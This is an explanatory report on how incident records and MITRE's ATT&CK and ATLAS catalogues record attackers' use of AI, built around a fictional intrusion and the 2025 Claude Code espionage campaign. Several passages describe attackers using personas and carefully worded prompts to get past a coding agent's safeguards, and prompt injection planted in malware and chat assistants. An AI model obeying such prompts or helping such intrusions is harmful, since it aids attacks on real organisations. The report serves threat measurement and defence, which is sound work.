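# Recording AI assistance in cyberattacks: threat taxonomies, incident databases and official reports

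## How attacks are recorded and what counts as AI assistance

Security analysts, companies and governments record cyberattacks, mostly using shared vocabularies, which are fixed lists of attacker behaviours, causes and effects, so that they can describe similar break-ins in the same way and count them. Analysts built most of these vocabularies before attackers had AI models to work with, as they do now. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) describes a recent example, based on research by the security company Palo Alto Networks. A suspected China-linked group combined Cairn, an AI framework for penetration testing (trying to break into a network to find its weaknesses), with two Chinese open models, DeepSeek and Zhipu GLM. The group targeted at least 19 organisations and got into, or took data from, 10 of them.

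Incident records can show how many attacks involve AI, and whether the number is rising, only if the people who wrote them had a place to note AI involvement. Here, AI involvement means any use of an AI model by an attacker in preparing or carrying out an operation. This broad definition covers both an attacker who has a chatbot fix the grammar of one email and one who hands most of a break-in to an AI program.

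### A simple intrusion

Halden Pumps is a fictional manufacturer in the European Union with 300 employees. One Monday an accounts clerk gets an email that appears to come from a supplier, with a link to an overdue invoice. The clerk clicks the link and opens the downloaded file. The file runs a small script that connects the clerk's computer to a server the attacker controls. The attacker uses that connection to list the user accounts on the network and pull an administrator's password out of the computer's memory. The attacker then signs in to the file server with the password and copies 40 gigabytes of pump designs and staff records. Eleven days later someone in IT notices the outgoing traffic, and Halden hires an incident response firm to work out what happened.

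The firm's analyst will probably describe the break-in in terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit, started in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the attacker's goal at a given moment, such as getting hold of credentials. A technique is how the attacker reaches that goal, for example by dumping credentials from the operating system. Each technique has a number, and many are divided into narrower sub-techniques. A procedure is the specific way one attacker carried out a technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for corporate networks in the October 2026 version, only a handful of which are needed to describe Halden's case.

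| What the attacker did | Tactic | Technique or sub-technique |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed the clerk a link | Initial Access | Spearphishing Link (T1566.002) |
| Got the clerk to open a file that ran a script | Execution | User Execution (T1204), Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) |
| Listed the user accounts | Discovery | Account Discovery (T1087) |
| Took a password from memory | Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping (T1003) |
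| Signed in to the file server | Lateral Movement | Remote Services (T1021) |
| Copied the files out through the same connection | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041) |

The left-hand column roughly corresponds to the procedures, which ATT&CK records as free text, usually very short. MITRE's *Phishing* page for Spearphishing Link has dozens, and a typical one reads "APT1 has sent spearphishing emails containing hyperlinks to malicious files." A single procedure can cover several techniques. MITRE (2020), describing how it designed the catalogue, gave the example of an attacker who uses the scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into a Windows process and scrape passwords from its memory. ATT&CK lists using PowerShell, injecting code and scraping passwords as three separate techniques.

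MITRE's ATT&CK links procedures to software, groups and campaigns rather than to victims, so Halden will never have its own page. A group is a cluster of activity that analysts track under a common name, though MITRE warns that one organisation's version of a group may overlap only partly with another's. A campaign is a set of intrusions over a specific period with common targets and objectives. If the same attacker hit nine other pump makers that spring, all ten break-ins could be recorded as one campaign, so a count of campaigns could greatly understate the number of break-ins. MITRE works mainly from public reports, and it notes that a campaign page lists only the techniques mentioned in open sources. If Halden and its responders publish nothing, ATT&CK will not record the case.

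### The same intrusion in two other records

The response firm might also contribute the case to an incident database. Many such entries use VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, a common language for describing incidents that is meant to help organisations measure and manage risk. The person coding the case records who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and how those assets were affected. These are the four main axes of VERIS. Halden's entry would have an external actor, a mix of social, malware and hacking actions, a clerk's computer and a file server as the assets, and a loss of confidentiality. The email would be coded as two values, action.social.variety.Phishing and action.social.vector.Email, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense links to the Phishing technique in ATT&CK.

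A report to a regulator is likely to be less detailed. MISP is a platform where organisations share threat information and label it with common tags. Its tags for large-scale incidents under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, are one guide to what such a report might contain. They mainly cover the nature of the incident, meaning its underlying cause, and its impact, meaning the effect on services and the sector affected. Halden's theft is hardly large-scale, but under these tags it would be classed as a malicious act in manufacturing with no interruption of service. The description might include a line about the phishing email.

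Organisations can exchange records in STIX, a machine-readable format for describing attackers, campaigns and malware. STIX is a standard of the industry consortium OASIS.

Nothing about AI appears in any of these Halden records, and that is correct, since so far the attacker has not used any.

### Adding a model

The same attacker could do this again with help from a language model, a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to text. The attacker would paste in a page from the supplier's website, ask for a payment reminder in the same tone, read the result and send it.

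A coding agent goes further because it is a language model inside a software loop that lets it run a command, read the output and choose the next command. The model needs tool access, which is a connection to programs such as a command line or a network scanner. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for these connections. Once the clerk has opened the file, the attacker connects the agent to the clerk's computer, tells it to find and copy the design files, and leaves it to work unattended. The agent lists the accounts, takes the password, signs in and copies the files.

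Every row in the table above keeps its tactic and technique number when an attacker uses AI. MITRE intended this, writing in 2020 that ATT&CK profiles behaviour in a manner "agnostic of the tools the group may use". This is sensible for defenders, because an alert for password dumping should go off whether a person or an AI typed the command. But it makes AI use harder to track, especially if AI mostly makes old methods faster, since a catalogue of methods is unlikely to show that change. *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 suggested this pattern, with attacks increasing in speed and scale but still using methods defenders already face.

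The VERIS entry has the same problem. In its guide to translating between VERIS and ATT&CK, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes malware as "automated activity" and hacking as "hands-on-keyboard activity". An agent that works through a network command by command is plainly both automated and hacking. A person coding the incident would presumably choose hacking, which would make the entry identical to one for a human intruder. The regulator would still receive a report of a malicious act in manufacturing.

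An analyst can record AI assistance in an ATT&CK procedure, which is free text, by adding a phrase such as "with an email drafted by a language model". But when a procedure has no such phrase, a reader cannot tell whether the analyst ruled AI out, never looked for it, or had no means of looking. ATT&CK has also begun to list some uses of AI as techniques in their own right, such as Query Public AI Services (T1682), which MITRE added in March 2026. This helps analysts record certain preparations for an attack, but not the AI assistance missing from the rows in Halden's table.

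Recording only "yes" in a new field would leave a lot out. The drafted email and the agent's afternoon in the network both count as AI involvement, but they differ in level of involvement. This is how much of a task the model did, from producing something for a human to use to running steps itself. Neither involvement nor its level establishes uplift, which is the difference AI made compared with the same attacker using the best tools available without it. Halden's attacker, for example, succeeded by hand the first time.

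### Attacks using AI and attacks on AI

Suppose instead that Halden has an internal chat assistant that can search the company's documents. The intruder uses no AI to break in, signs in with the stolen password and asks the assistant where the designs for the new pump are. MITRE covers this technique in ATLAS, its separate catalogue of threats to AI systems. MITRE's *Data from AI Services* defines it as using access to a victim's AI services to collect sensitive information. Another threat to AI systems is prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text that the model treats as instructions. MITRE (2026) has written scenarios for rehearsing prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

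In an attack using AI, the attacker uses a model as a tool, whereas an attack on AI targets an AI system. One operation can be both, as would have been the case if the attacker's agent had questioned Halden's assistant.

Attacks on AI can be confused with attacks that use AI. For example, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (September 2026) described a group that put a prompt injection into a malicious script to interfere with the AI tools defenders use to analyse code. An attacker can do this without using a model, so classifying the attack as AI-assisted requires separate evidence that the group used one.

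A single "AI-related" label doesn't separate intrusions in which the attacker used AI from those in which the intruder went through the victim's chat assistant. Suppose a database records 100 intrusions in one year. Attackers used AI in 10 of them and went through the victim's assistant in 5 others, so 15 entries get the label. The next year, the database records another 100 intrusions. Attackers used AI in only 5, but far more companies have installed assistants, and intruders went through them in 20 others, so 25 entries get the label. The number of labelled entries has risen by two thirds while attackers' use of AI has halved, and nobody can recover the separate figures from the label. Two yes-or-no fields, one for each kind of case, would have prevented this with almost no extra work.

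People who work on AI and security tend to deal with both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI, so they have a strong incentive to use one label for both. MITRE announced "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques together in its October 2026 release notes. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* reproduces the matrix from that release, which has prompt injection (T1698 and T1699) in the same grid as Query Public AI Services. The techniques have separate numbers, so a careful analyst can distinguish the two kinds, but searching the catalogue for "AI" and counting the results combines them.

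### Who can see the model

Every record is based on data from some party, its observer, and observers of the same intrusion can have very different views of it.

Halden, the victim, has the email, its own login records and the outgoing traffic. The email doesn't show whether a model drafted it. Commands that arrived faster than anyone can type might raise suspicion, but ordinary scripts are fast too. The incident responder examines the same material more closely and sometimes finds things the attacker left behind, possibly including a prompt or an agent's configuration file. A security vendor has many customers and may notice that ten pump makers received the same odd sequence of commands. Palo Alto Networks was in this position with the Cairn campaign, which none of the 19 targets could have seen in full.

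Only the AI provider, the company that runs the model, has logs that can contain both the request for the email and the agent's commands in sequence. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) takes cases from a year of investigations into how attackers misuse AI, carried out for Anthropic, an AI provider, and maps them onto ATT&CK. But a provider may not know who the victim was or whether the stolen password worked. It also has logs only for models it runs, so an attacker who runs an open model, of the kind the Cairn group used, on private hardware leaves no log with any provider.

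Journalists depend on what the others tell them. The article by Jones is based on the Palo Alto Networks report, so a database that treated the two as independent would count one observation twice. Similar duplication can occur without a journalist because, as MITRE points out, organisations often track the same activity under different names and from different vantage points. Halden could appear in a provider's report as an unnamed European manufacturer that an attacker targeted with an AI agent, and in the responder's files as an ordinary phishing case. These two records of the same break-in would differ on whether AI was involved because only the provider could see the model.

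AI assistance is hard to record mainly because most categories name the step an attacker took, not how the attacker did it, and because the victim often can't see the attacker using the model. MITRE acknowledges the visibility problem in the detection note for *Query Public AI Services* (2026), the technique it created to record AI use: "Much of this takes place outside the visibility of the target organization." It advises concentrating on related stages such as initial access. At Halden, that means going back to the phishing email, which could read the same whether a person or a model wrote it. A "yes" or "no" on AI is therefore of little use unless the record also names the observer and the evidence basis, meaning what the claim rests on, such as provider logs, a recovered prompt or merely the style of the code.

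## What policymakers need the records to show

What else a record should contain depends on who will use it. A regulator deciding whether to restrict an AI model needs to know how much the model helped attackers. A national response team deciding how many people to keep on call needs to know how many serious incidents it could face in one week, whether or not AI caused them. Public bodies in the UK and the EU have raised both kinds of question but so far have had little data to answer them.

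### What public bodies want to know

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, contains the most explicit complaint about missing data. The UK's AI Security Institute published the review with the support of more than 30 nations and international organisations, according to ASIS International's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The review cites strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations, but describes AI's exact effect on the frequency of attacks as unknown. The evidence comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which "rarely allow for confident attribution" because other factors, such as better detection by defenders, could explain any trend.

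A table in the review lists the trend in each threat alongside AI's likely contribution. For example, data theft grew between 2024 and 2025, and by one count the volume taken by ten major ransomware families rose 92.7%. The review rates AI's contribution to this as limited and probably secondary, but notes that some attackers would be unlikely to attack at all without AI. Policymakers would want to know how many such attackers there are, but the table doesn't give a number.

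The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in January 2024 that AI lowers the barrier for novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists. Its 2025 assessment, which looks ahead to 2027, said AI-enabled tools would "highly likely" give more state and non-state actors the ability to break into networks. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* quotes the assessment's further prediction that the volume and impact of intrusions will rise. Checking these forecasts in 2027 will require not only a count of AI-assisted attacks but also records of what attackers of a given skill could do at the start and end of the forecast period.

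In *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, 2026) asks how national response teams should choose between incidents that all meet the legal reporting threshold, and who will support sector teams once national capacity runs out. It also sets out the European AI Office's powers over providers of the riskiest general-purpose models. From August 2026, the Office can investigate these providers, require them to reduce risks, fine them up to 3% of global turnover and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall a model. Attackers' use of a model would be a weak reason to recall it, since they also use email and PowerShell. The Office would need to know what the model added to their capabilities.

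ENISA's own statistics don't yet help much with this. The executive summary of *Threat Landscape 2026* (ENISA, 2026) gives percentages for denial-of-service attacks, unauthorised access, espionage and the sectors attackers hit. For AI, ENISA reports only a "continued integration" into malicious activity in its review of the year.

### Six different quantities

Someone who claims that AI is driving cyberattacks could be talking about any of six quantities, each with its own unit and denominator.

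| Quantity | Unit of count | Denominator | Fields needed | A decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: the share of attacks with AI involvement | One attack | All attacks that someone examined for AI | AI involvement, whether anyone looked, observer, evidence basis | How many investigators to train in AI misuse |
| Depth: the stages at which attackers use AI, and how autonomously it works | One stage of one attack | All stages of attacks with AI involvement | Technique, AI involvement in that technique, level of involvement | Which requests AI providers should block |
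| Reach: whether less skilled attackers now do more | One attacker or group | All known attackers of the same prior skill | Prior skill, techniques completed, date | Whether small firms need stronger protection |
| Speed and cost per target | One target | All intrusions with known times (speed), all targets tried (cost) | Start and end times, number of operators, targets tried | How quickly firms must be able to respond |
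| Harm | One unit of loss, such as a euro or an hour of downtime | All attacks with AI involvement, for an average per attack | Losses, data stolen, length of disruption | Which incidents response teams handle first |
| Uplift | One attack, compared with the same attack without AI | All attacks with AI involvement | The fields above, plus an estimate of the outcome without AI | Whether to restrict a model |

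The choice of denominator can greatly change a figure. In the summary of its *Threat Landscape 2025*, ENISA put AI-supported phishing at more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide. A later chapter, citing the security company KnowBe4, gives the figure as a share of phishing emails, over 80% of which reportedly used AI "to some extent" between September 2024 and February 2025. These claims differ because social engineering also includes phone scams and fake job offers, and neither figure is a share of attacks. If one campaign sends 8,000 AI-written emails and 20 others each send 100 human-written emails, AI is involved in 80% of the emails but only one of the 21 campaigns, or about 5%.

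Counting by attacker can also inflate the figures. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI models, cites the security company CrowdStrike for an 89% rise in one year in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". On that wording, an attack counts if the group behind it uses AI, even if nobody used AI in that attack. If a large group starts translating its emails with a chatbot, all its attacks move into the category, and the count rises even if the group attacks no more often than before.

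The paper calls its figures severe underestimates, and the true totals may well be much higher. Under-reporting distorts the growth rate only if its extent changes from year to year, which it probably does. In its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, attributed a rise in cybercrime's share of its observations both to a genuine trend and to its own expanded monitoring. Counts of media reports have a similar weakness. ENISA cautions that more reporting of a threat can reflect the audience's interest rather than more attacks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* describes criminal misuse of AI as having "many incidents and rapid growth", and its incident data comes from the OECD's monitor of media reports.

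Companies that can see how their models are used can most easily measure how deeply attackers rely on AI. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) summarises the mapping by Guru and colleagues, which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In 560 accounts (67.3%), attackers used AI to prepare, for instance by writing malware. In 54 (6.5%), they used it to move through a network they had already entered (lateral movement). Over the year, their use of AI for account discovery rose 8.9% and their use of it for phishing fell 8.6%, which suggests a shift towards the later stages of an attack. But every account used AI, so these percentages can't measure how common AI is in attacks generally.

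In the same data, the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. With such a small gap, analysts can no longer judge skill by counting techniques, as they often have. Anthropic says the gap is small because AI now does the technical work for less skilled attackers. That is plausible, but without figures for similar attackers before they had AI, nobody can tell whether the gap used to be wider.

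Speed is much easier to measure, and for many purposes it doesn't require an AI field. ENISA's July document cites industry research that puts the median time from first access to data theft at 72 minutes. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) covers a later ENISA warning that AI is shortening the time to exploitation. If intruders steal data after 72 minutes, a company that needs a day to approve an emergency change is too slow, whether or not the intruders used AI. Recording the times of first access and data theft for each incident is enough to show this. An AI field is needed only to find out whether AI is why attacks have become faster.

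The number of incidents is a poor guide to harm. Hacktivists were behind almost 80% of the incidents in ENISA's 2025 edition, mostly small denial-of-service attacks that did very little damage. In the 2026 edition, financially motivated attacks made up 29.3% of incidents, yet ENISA rated them, ransomware in particular, as having the most short-term impact. So even if AI were involved in most attacks, it might be involved in little of the damage, and the reverse is also possible.

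### Why "AI was used" cannot supply uplift

Uplift is the hardest of the six to measure because it depends on something that didn't happen. For one attacker and one target, let Y₁ be the outcome when the attacker uses AI. Let Y₀ be the outcome when the same attacker goes after the same target with the best tools available without AI. Uplift is the difference:

U = Y₁ − Y₀

Y can be anything an analyst is able to measure, such as networks entered, euros stolen or hours worked.

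Because Halden Pumps is fictional, we can specify both outcomes. The attacker works for nine hours by hand or half an hour with the agent, and steals the same 40 gigabytes either way. The uplift is zero in stolen data and minus 8.5 hours in working time, which the attacker can use to target other pump makers. In a real intrusion, only one of the two outcomes occurs. If the attacker used AI, the record contains at best Y₁, the outcome with AI, and a field reading "AI was used" shows only that the recorded outcome is Y₁.

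Comparing attackers who use AI with attackers who don't fails to establish how much AI helped, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose a database shows that attackers with AI get into 30% of their targets and attackers without it get into 20%. If the AI users would have managed 20% unaided, the uplift is 10 percentage points. But the database would show the same figures if the AI users were better attackers to begin with and would have managed 29% unaided, in which case the uplift is one point.

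Laboratory researchers can observe outcomes both with and without AI. In its chapter on biological and chemical weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with AI and with a baseline such as internet access alone. These studies provide a different kind of evidence from incident records, because researchers choose the tasks. A study of cyberattacks would also need a tougher baseline, since attackers without AI still have ordinary hacking software.

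For real attacks, analysts have to estimate Y₀, and some extra fields in the records would help. The most useful is the attacker's prior skill, because what a group achieved before it had AI is the best guide to what it would achieve without AI now. Analysts have to judge that skill from earlier cases, since a novice with a good agent may look like an expert. Recording the time taken would let them compare an attack with the same group's earlier intrusions. Recording the number of operators per target would show where AI saved labour without changing the outcome, as at Halden.

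The fourth field is failed attempts. If a group used to get into 5 of 50 targets and now, with AI, gets into 10 of 1,000, its victims have doubled but its success rate has fallen from 10% to 1%. Someone who saw only the successes would probably conclude that AI had made the group better at breaking in, when it had mainly allowed the group to try more often. Palo Alto Networks could count both targets and successes for the Cairn campaign, which a single victim filing a report can't do.

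### The case against more fields

Every field takes time to fill in, often in the middle of an emergency. ENISA expects mandatory reporting and the growing number of regulated companies to increase the volume of reports sharply just as AI speeds up attacks, and it sees a risk of surges that exceed national capacity. Reports of software flaws have already caused a similar problem. ENISA says the maintainers of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, shut down their disclosure programme in January 2026 because they couldn't handle the volume and noise.

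Adding questions to a reporting form also leads to more guesses. Of the 4,875 incidents in ENISA's 2025 edition, 28.5% had no specific sector, and a victim's sector is far easier to establish than whether a model wrote an email. ENISA could leave the sector as unknown, but if a form requires a yes or no about AI, some responders will put "no" because they saw no sign of it and others will put "yes" because the email was suspiciously well written. Anyone who later counts the answers won't be able to tell which were guesses.

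MITRE objects, more fundamentally, that defenders need to detect behaviour rather than tools. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* similarly argues that existing detections still work against attackers' AI-generated code and phishing lures "because the delivered artifact is what matters".

This is a good argument about detection, but policymakers don't write detection rules, and behaviour alone can be a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored espionage operation in which its coding agent, Claude Code, performed most of the tasks with little human input. The attackers used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk attackers in Anthropic's data, yet the operation scored 100, the maximum on the company's risk scale. Sophos wants analysts to label AI's role, and calls a statistic such as "AI-related incidents are up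 300%" meaningless if it mixes attacks using AI with attacks on AI.

The burden and the guessing are harder to dismiss. They are good reasons to ask very little of most people who report an incident.

### The smallest useful set

Five short entries, added to the techniques, sector and losses that many records already contain, would serve most of the decisions in the table:

- AI involvement, with three options: found, looked for but not found, and not examined.
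- If found, the latest stage at which the attacker used AI, and the level of involvement there.
- The observer and the evidence basis.
- The time of first access and the time the attacker reached the goal.
- The number of targets tried and the number entered, if the observer knows them.

The "not examined" option is probably the most valuable part of the form. Suppose responders examine 200 of 1,000 incidents for AI one year and find it in 40, then examine 400 of 1,000 the next year and find it in 80. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", and unexamined cases are recorded as "no", AI involvement appears to double from 4% to 8%. With the third option, the records would instead show AI in 20% of examined cases in both years. That rate may not hold for the unexamined cases, since responders tend to look for AI where they already suspect it.

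Halden's staff shouldn't have to answer any of this in the first day or two, whatever else the law requires them to report. The default answer can be "Not examined" until the response firm or a database's analyst has seen the evidence. Responders can take the timestamps from logs they go through anyway.

These entries don't cover reach or uplift. Prior skill, operators per target and a full count of failures take investigation to establish, so it makes sense to collect them for only a small sample of cases, perhaps one in fifty. Censuses have similarly used a short form for every household and a long one for a few. Investigators could also check the sampled cases thoroughly for AI use, including by asking AI providers to search their logs, which would give a better idea of what the unexamined cases contain. The sample has to be random, because investigators who choose their own cases will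 tend to choose spectacular ones, and the AI Office could then judge a model by the few attacks in which it helped most.

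## What MITRE's frameworks record about attackers' use of AI

MITRE has been adding AI entries to ATT&CK since 2024, so analysts can already note AI involvement there. So far these entries cover the work that supports an intrusion, such as getting access to a chatbot or preparing a lure, much better than an intrusion that a model carries out.

### The entries, oldest first

The oldest is Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007), added in 2024 as a sub-technique of Obtain Capabilities. It belongs to the Resource Development tactic, which covers what attackers assemble before an attack, such as servers, accounts and tools. The sub-technique applies when an attacker gets access to an AI tool or service. It would apply to Halden's attacker after they signed up for a chatbot, and the record would show the same single entry whether the chatbot then fixed one email or ran the whole break-in.

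Attackers need access to a model before they can use it, so T1588.007 could serve as a rough flag for AI involvement if analysts always added it. They may not, because a public report can describe in detail what a group asked a chatbot but not how the group got its account, which leaves a careful analyst with no evidence to cite for the technique. The distinction between obtaining and developing a capability is also unclear. An attacker who downloads an open model and trains it on old phishing emails has arguably developed a capability, which would fall under Develop Capabilities (T1587).

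Version 19, which MITRE released on 28 April 2026, added two more techniques. Query Public AI Services (T1682) comes under Reconnaissance, the tactic for gathering information about a target. MITRE defines it as querying publicly accessible AI services, such as language models, "to support targeting and operations". An attacker might ask which organisations to target, who works there, what technology they run or what embarrassing facts could be used for extortion. MITRE's two examples are APT42, an Iranian group that used language models to search for official email addresses and research potential business partners, and Kimsuky, a North Korean group that used them to find think tanks, government bodies and experts to send phishing emails to.

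The word "public" in the technique's name is a problem because an attacker who runs an open model on private hardware can ask the same questions without querying a public service. The name is also broader than the tactic. Asking a chatbot to write malware is literally a query to a public AI service, but it isn't reconnaissance. MITRE refers readers to Generate Content for making materials and to T1588.007 for getting access to AI tools. Halden's attacker could therefore produce three entries in one afternoon by opening a chatbot account, asking who works in the accounts department and having the model draft the email. An attacker who opens an account and has an agent carry out the intrusion into the network might produce only one, so counting AI entries would make the first attacker look like the heavier user of AI.

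Generate Content (T1683), also from version 19, belongs to Resource Development and has two sub-techniques. One covers audio, images and video, including synthetic voices, video altered during a live call and forged identity documents. According to its description, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, attackers may produce such content by hand with editing tools, with AI, or through a third-party service. A passport forged in Photoshop and one made by an image model therefore get the same ID. That makes sense for a company trying to spot forged passports, but a count of T1683 doesn't show how often attackers used AI.

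Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026. The totals in MITRE's release notes are five techniques and four sub-techniques higher than in version 19, which matches the nine additions that Rees marks as new. Two of the nine are direct and indirect prompt injection, which come under Execution, the tactic for getting malicious instructions to run. Another, listed under Stealth, is Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696), a name that refers to automation in general. The Japanese security writer 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, lists two further additions, using AI agents to take data out and stealing app-specific passwords to get around multi-factor authentication, though the password theft need not involve AI.

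Taking data out through an AI agent could mean two different attacks, depending on whose agent it is. An intruder might trick Halden's own assistant into sending the pump designs to an outside address, which is an attack on AI, or have their own agent copy the designs, which is an attack using AI. As with prompt injection, the technique alone wouldn't show whether the attacker used a model.

### One campaign in 26 rows

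Campaign C0062, the Claude Code espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, is the best test of these categories. It scored the maximum on Anthropic's risk scale. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* dates it to September 2025 and attributes it to a group probably linked to China. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It gave Claude Code access to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, split the attack into small tasks, and used invented personas and carefully worded prompts to get past the model's safeguards.

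According to MITRE's descriptions, Claude Code scanned the targets' internet addresses and looked for weaknesses. It found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. It researched how to exploit the flaw, wrote the exploit and used it to get in. It then mapped the network, pulled authentication certificates from configuration files and tested stolen credentials on other devices. It looked up which database accounts had high privileges, created a backdoor account and gathered data. Finally, it wrote a summary of what it had collected, which a human operator reviewed and approved before the data left the network.

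MITRE maps all of this to 26 techniques and sub-techniques, one per row, each with a sentence or so of free text. In an August 2026 copy of the page, which already included version 19's Generate Content, the rows divide up as follows:

| What the row contains | Number of rows |
|---|---|
| T1588.007, for getting access to Claude Code | 1 |
| Another technique, with Claude Code named in the free text | 22 |
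| Another technique, with no mention of Claude Code | 3 |

A database query for T1588.007 finds the campaign, but the matching row records only that the attackers obtained access to Claude Code "to support cyber intrusion operations". MITRE records Claude Code's lookup of the accounts only in the free text for Account Discovery (T1087). A query for Query Public AI Services, the technique whose name most plainly refers to AI use, finds APT42's web research but not this operation, because MITRE didn't list the technique for the campaign. That follows from the definitions, since Claude Code was scanning networks rather than answering questions about them.

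Searching the free text is an unreliable workaround. A search for "Claude Code" returns 23 of the 26 rows but would miss an attacker who used another company's model. "LLM", the abbreviation MITRE uses for APT42 and Kimsuky, returns none. "AI" returns all 26 because every description begins with the campaign's name, which contains "AI-orchestrated". These include the row about open-source hacking tools, where nothing indicates that a model was involved. An analyst could sort 26 rows by hand in ten minutes, but couldn't do this for the whole catalogue every time someone wants a figure.

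Even a careful reader couldn't classify some rows. In the row for Valid Accounts (T1078), the attackers used stolen credentials to sign in to databases and other internal systems, but it is unclear whether a person or Claude Code did so. The next row, for the narrower Local Accounts (T1078.003), names Claude Code. Another row covers servers that the attackers used to coordinate several tools and track progress between sessions. These servers were probably essential to running the agents, but Claude Code isn't mentioned.

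The page's few details on the level of involvement are also in the free text. In the row for Automated Collection (T1119), Claude Code collected and processed data "without human direction". In the row for Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567), a person approved the step. Policymakers would care a great deal about this difference, but a program reading only the coded fields would miss it. All 26 rows cite the same report, so despite their detail they are one source's account of the campaign.

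### Where ATLAS overlaps

MITRE built ATLAS for attacks on AI systems but kept ATT&CK's layout of tactics and techniques, with numbers that begin with AML. The two frameworks share some tactics, including Reconnaissance. In the ATLAS data file, MITRE numbers it AML.TA0002 and cross-references the ATT&CK tactic of the same name. The ATLAS version is narrower and covers gathering information to obtain a victim's AI artefacts, target its AI capabilities or tailor an attack to the models it uses. Finding out which company supplied Halden's chat assistant would fit this version, but using a chatbot to find out who pays Halden's invoices would belong in ATT&CK.

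ATLAS also has some entries for attackers' own use of generative AI. One of them, Generate Deepfakes, overlaps with much of the audio and video part of ATT&CK's Generate Content, but a deepfake must be made with AI. An analyst could therefore count AI-made media separately from other media more easily with ATLAS, but only in cases recorded in a catalogue about attacks on AI.

Prompt injection, which both catalogues now include, is their biggest overlap. ATLAS has one technique for it, AML.T0051, within which MITRE distinguishes prompts that attackers enter directly, prompts that a model takes in from another source during normal operation, and prompts set off by a user's action or a system event. ATT&CK has separate techniques for direct and indirect injection, with no parent technique. If an intruder used both, that would count as one technique in ATLAS and two in ATT&CK.

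Indirect prompt injection is usually easy to classify as an attack on AI, because the model belongs to someone other than the attacker. MITRE's *Indirect* entry describes malicious text that reaches a model through a separate channel, such as a website or database, and may be hidden from the person using the model.

Direct injection is much more confusing. MITRE's *Direct* defines it as entering prompts as a user of the model, either to gain a foothold in a system or "to misuse the LLM itself", for example to generate harmful content. That definition covers the C0062 attackers, who used personas to get past Claude Code's safeguards, and would also cover an intruder who typed malicious instructions into Halden's assistant. Both get AML.T0051.000, even though the model belongs to the victim in the Halden case and was the attackers' tool against about 30 organisations in C0062. If ATT&CK's Direct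 Prompt Injection is equally broad, an analyst could add it to C0062 and create a row that looks like an attack on AI but describes how the attackers got past their own tool's safeguards.

A sensible rule is to use ATT&CK for what attackers do to ordinary systems, whether or not they use an AI model, and ATLAS for what they do to a victim's AI. Where both catalogues have an entry for the same step, the analyst should make one the main entry and the other a cross-reference, so that nobody counts the step twice. If an attacker got around an AI tool's safeguards, the analyst should note that separately, because it shows that the attacker used AI even if no victim had any.

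### Five ways to extend ATT&CK

MITRE could record the missing information about C0062 in at least five ways. The table shows how each would affect the campaign's 26 rows and the catalogue for corporate networks. For the new techniques and the new tactic, it shows the effects if MITRE keeps the additions to a minimum.

| Extension | Rows for C0062 | Additions to the catalogue | Double counting | What a query could find |
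|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new technique for delegating work to an AI agent | 27 | 1 technique | One extra row for work already listed | Campaigns that used an agent, but not the steps it carried out |
| An AI sub-technique under every technique | 35 | 227 sub-techniques | A second row for many steps | Techniques a model carried out, but not always the exact sub-technique |
| A new AI tactic with two techniques | 28 | 1 tactic, 2 techniques | Two extra rows for work already listed | Campaigns that used AI in either way, but not the steps |
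| An attribute on each procedure | 26 | 1 field | None | Any step in which a model was involved |
| An attribute on the campaign | 26 | 1 field | None | Campaigns with any AI involvement |

Adding a new technique would disrupt the matrix least, and it is how MITRE has handled AI so far. The technique could be called, say, Delegate Task to AI Agent. It would separate attackers who use agents from those who only chat with a model. But its description for C0062 would have to summarise 22 different steps in a paragraph, much as the one under T1588.007 now does in a sentence. A researcher who wanted to know how often agents carry out account discovery would still have to read free text.

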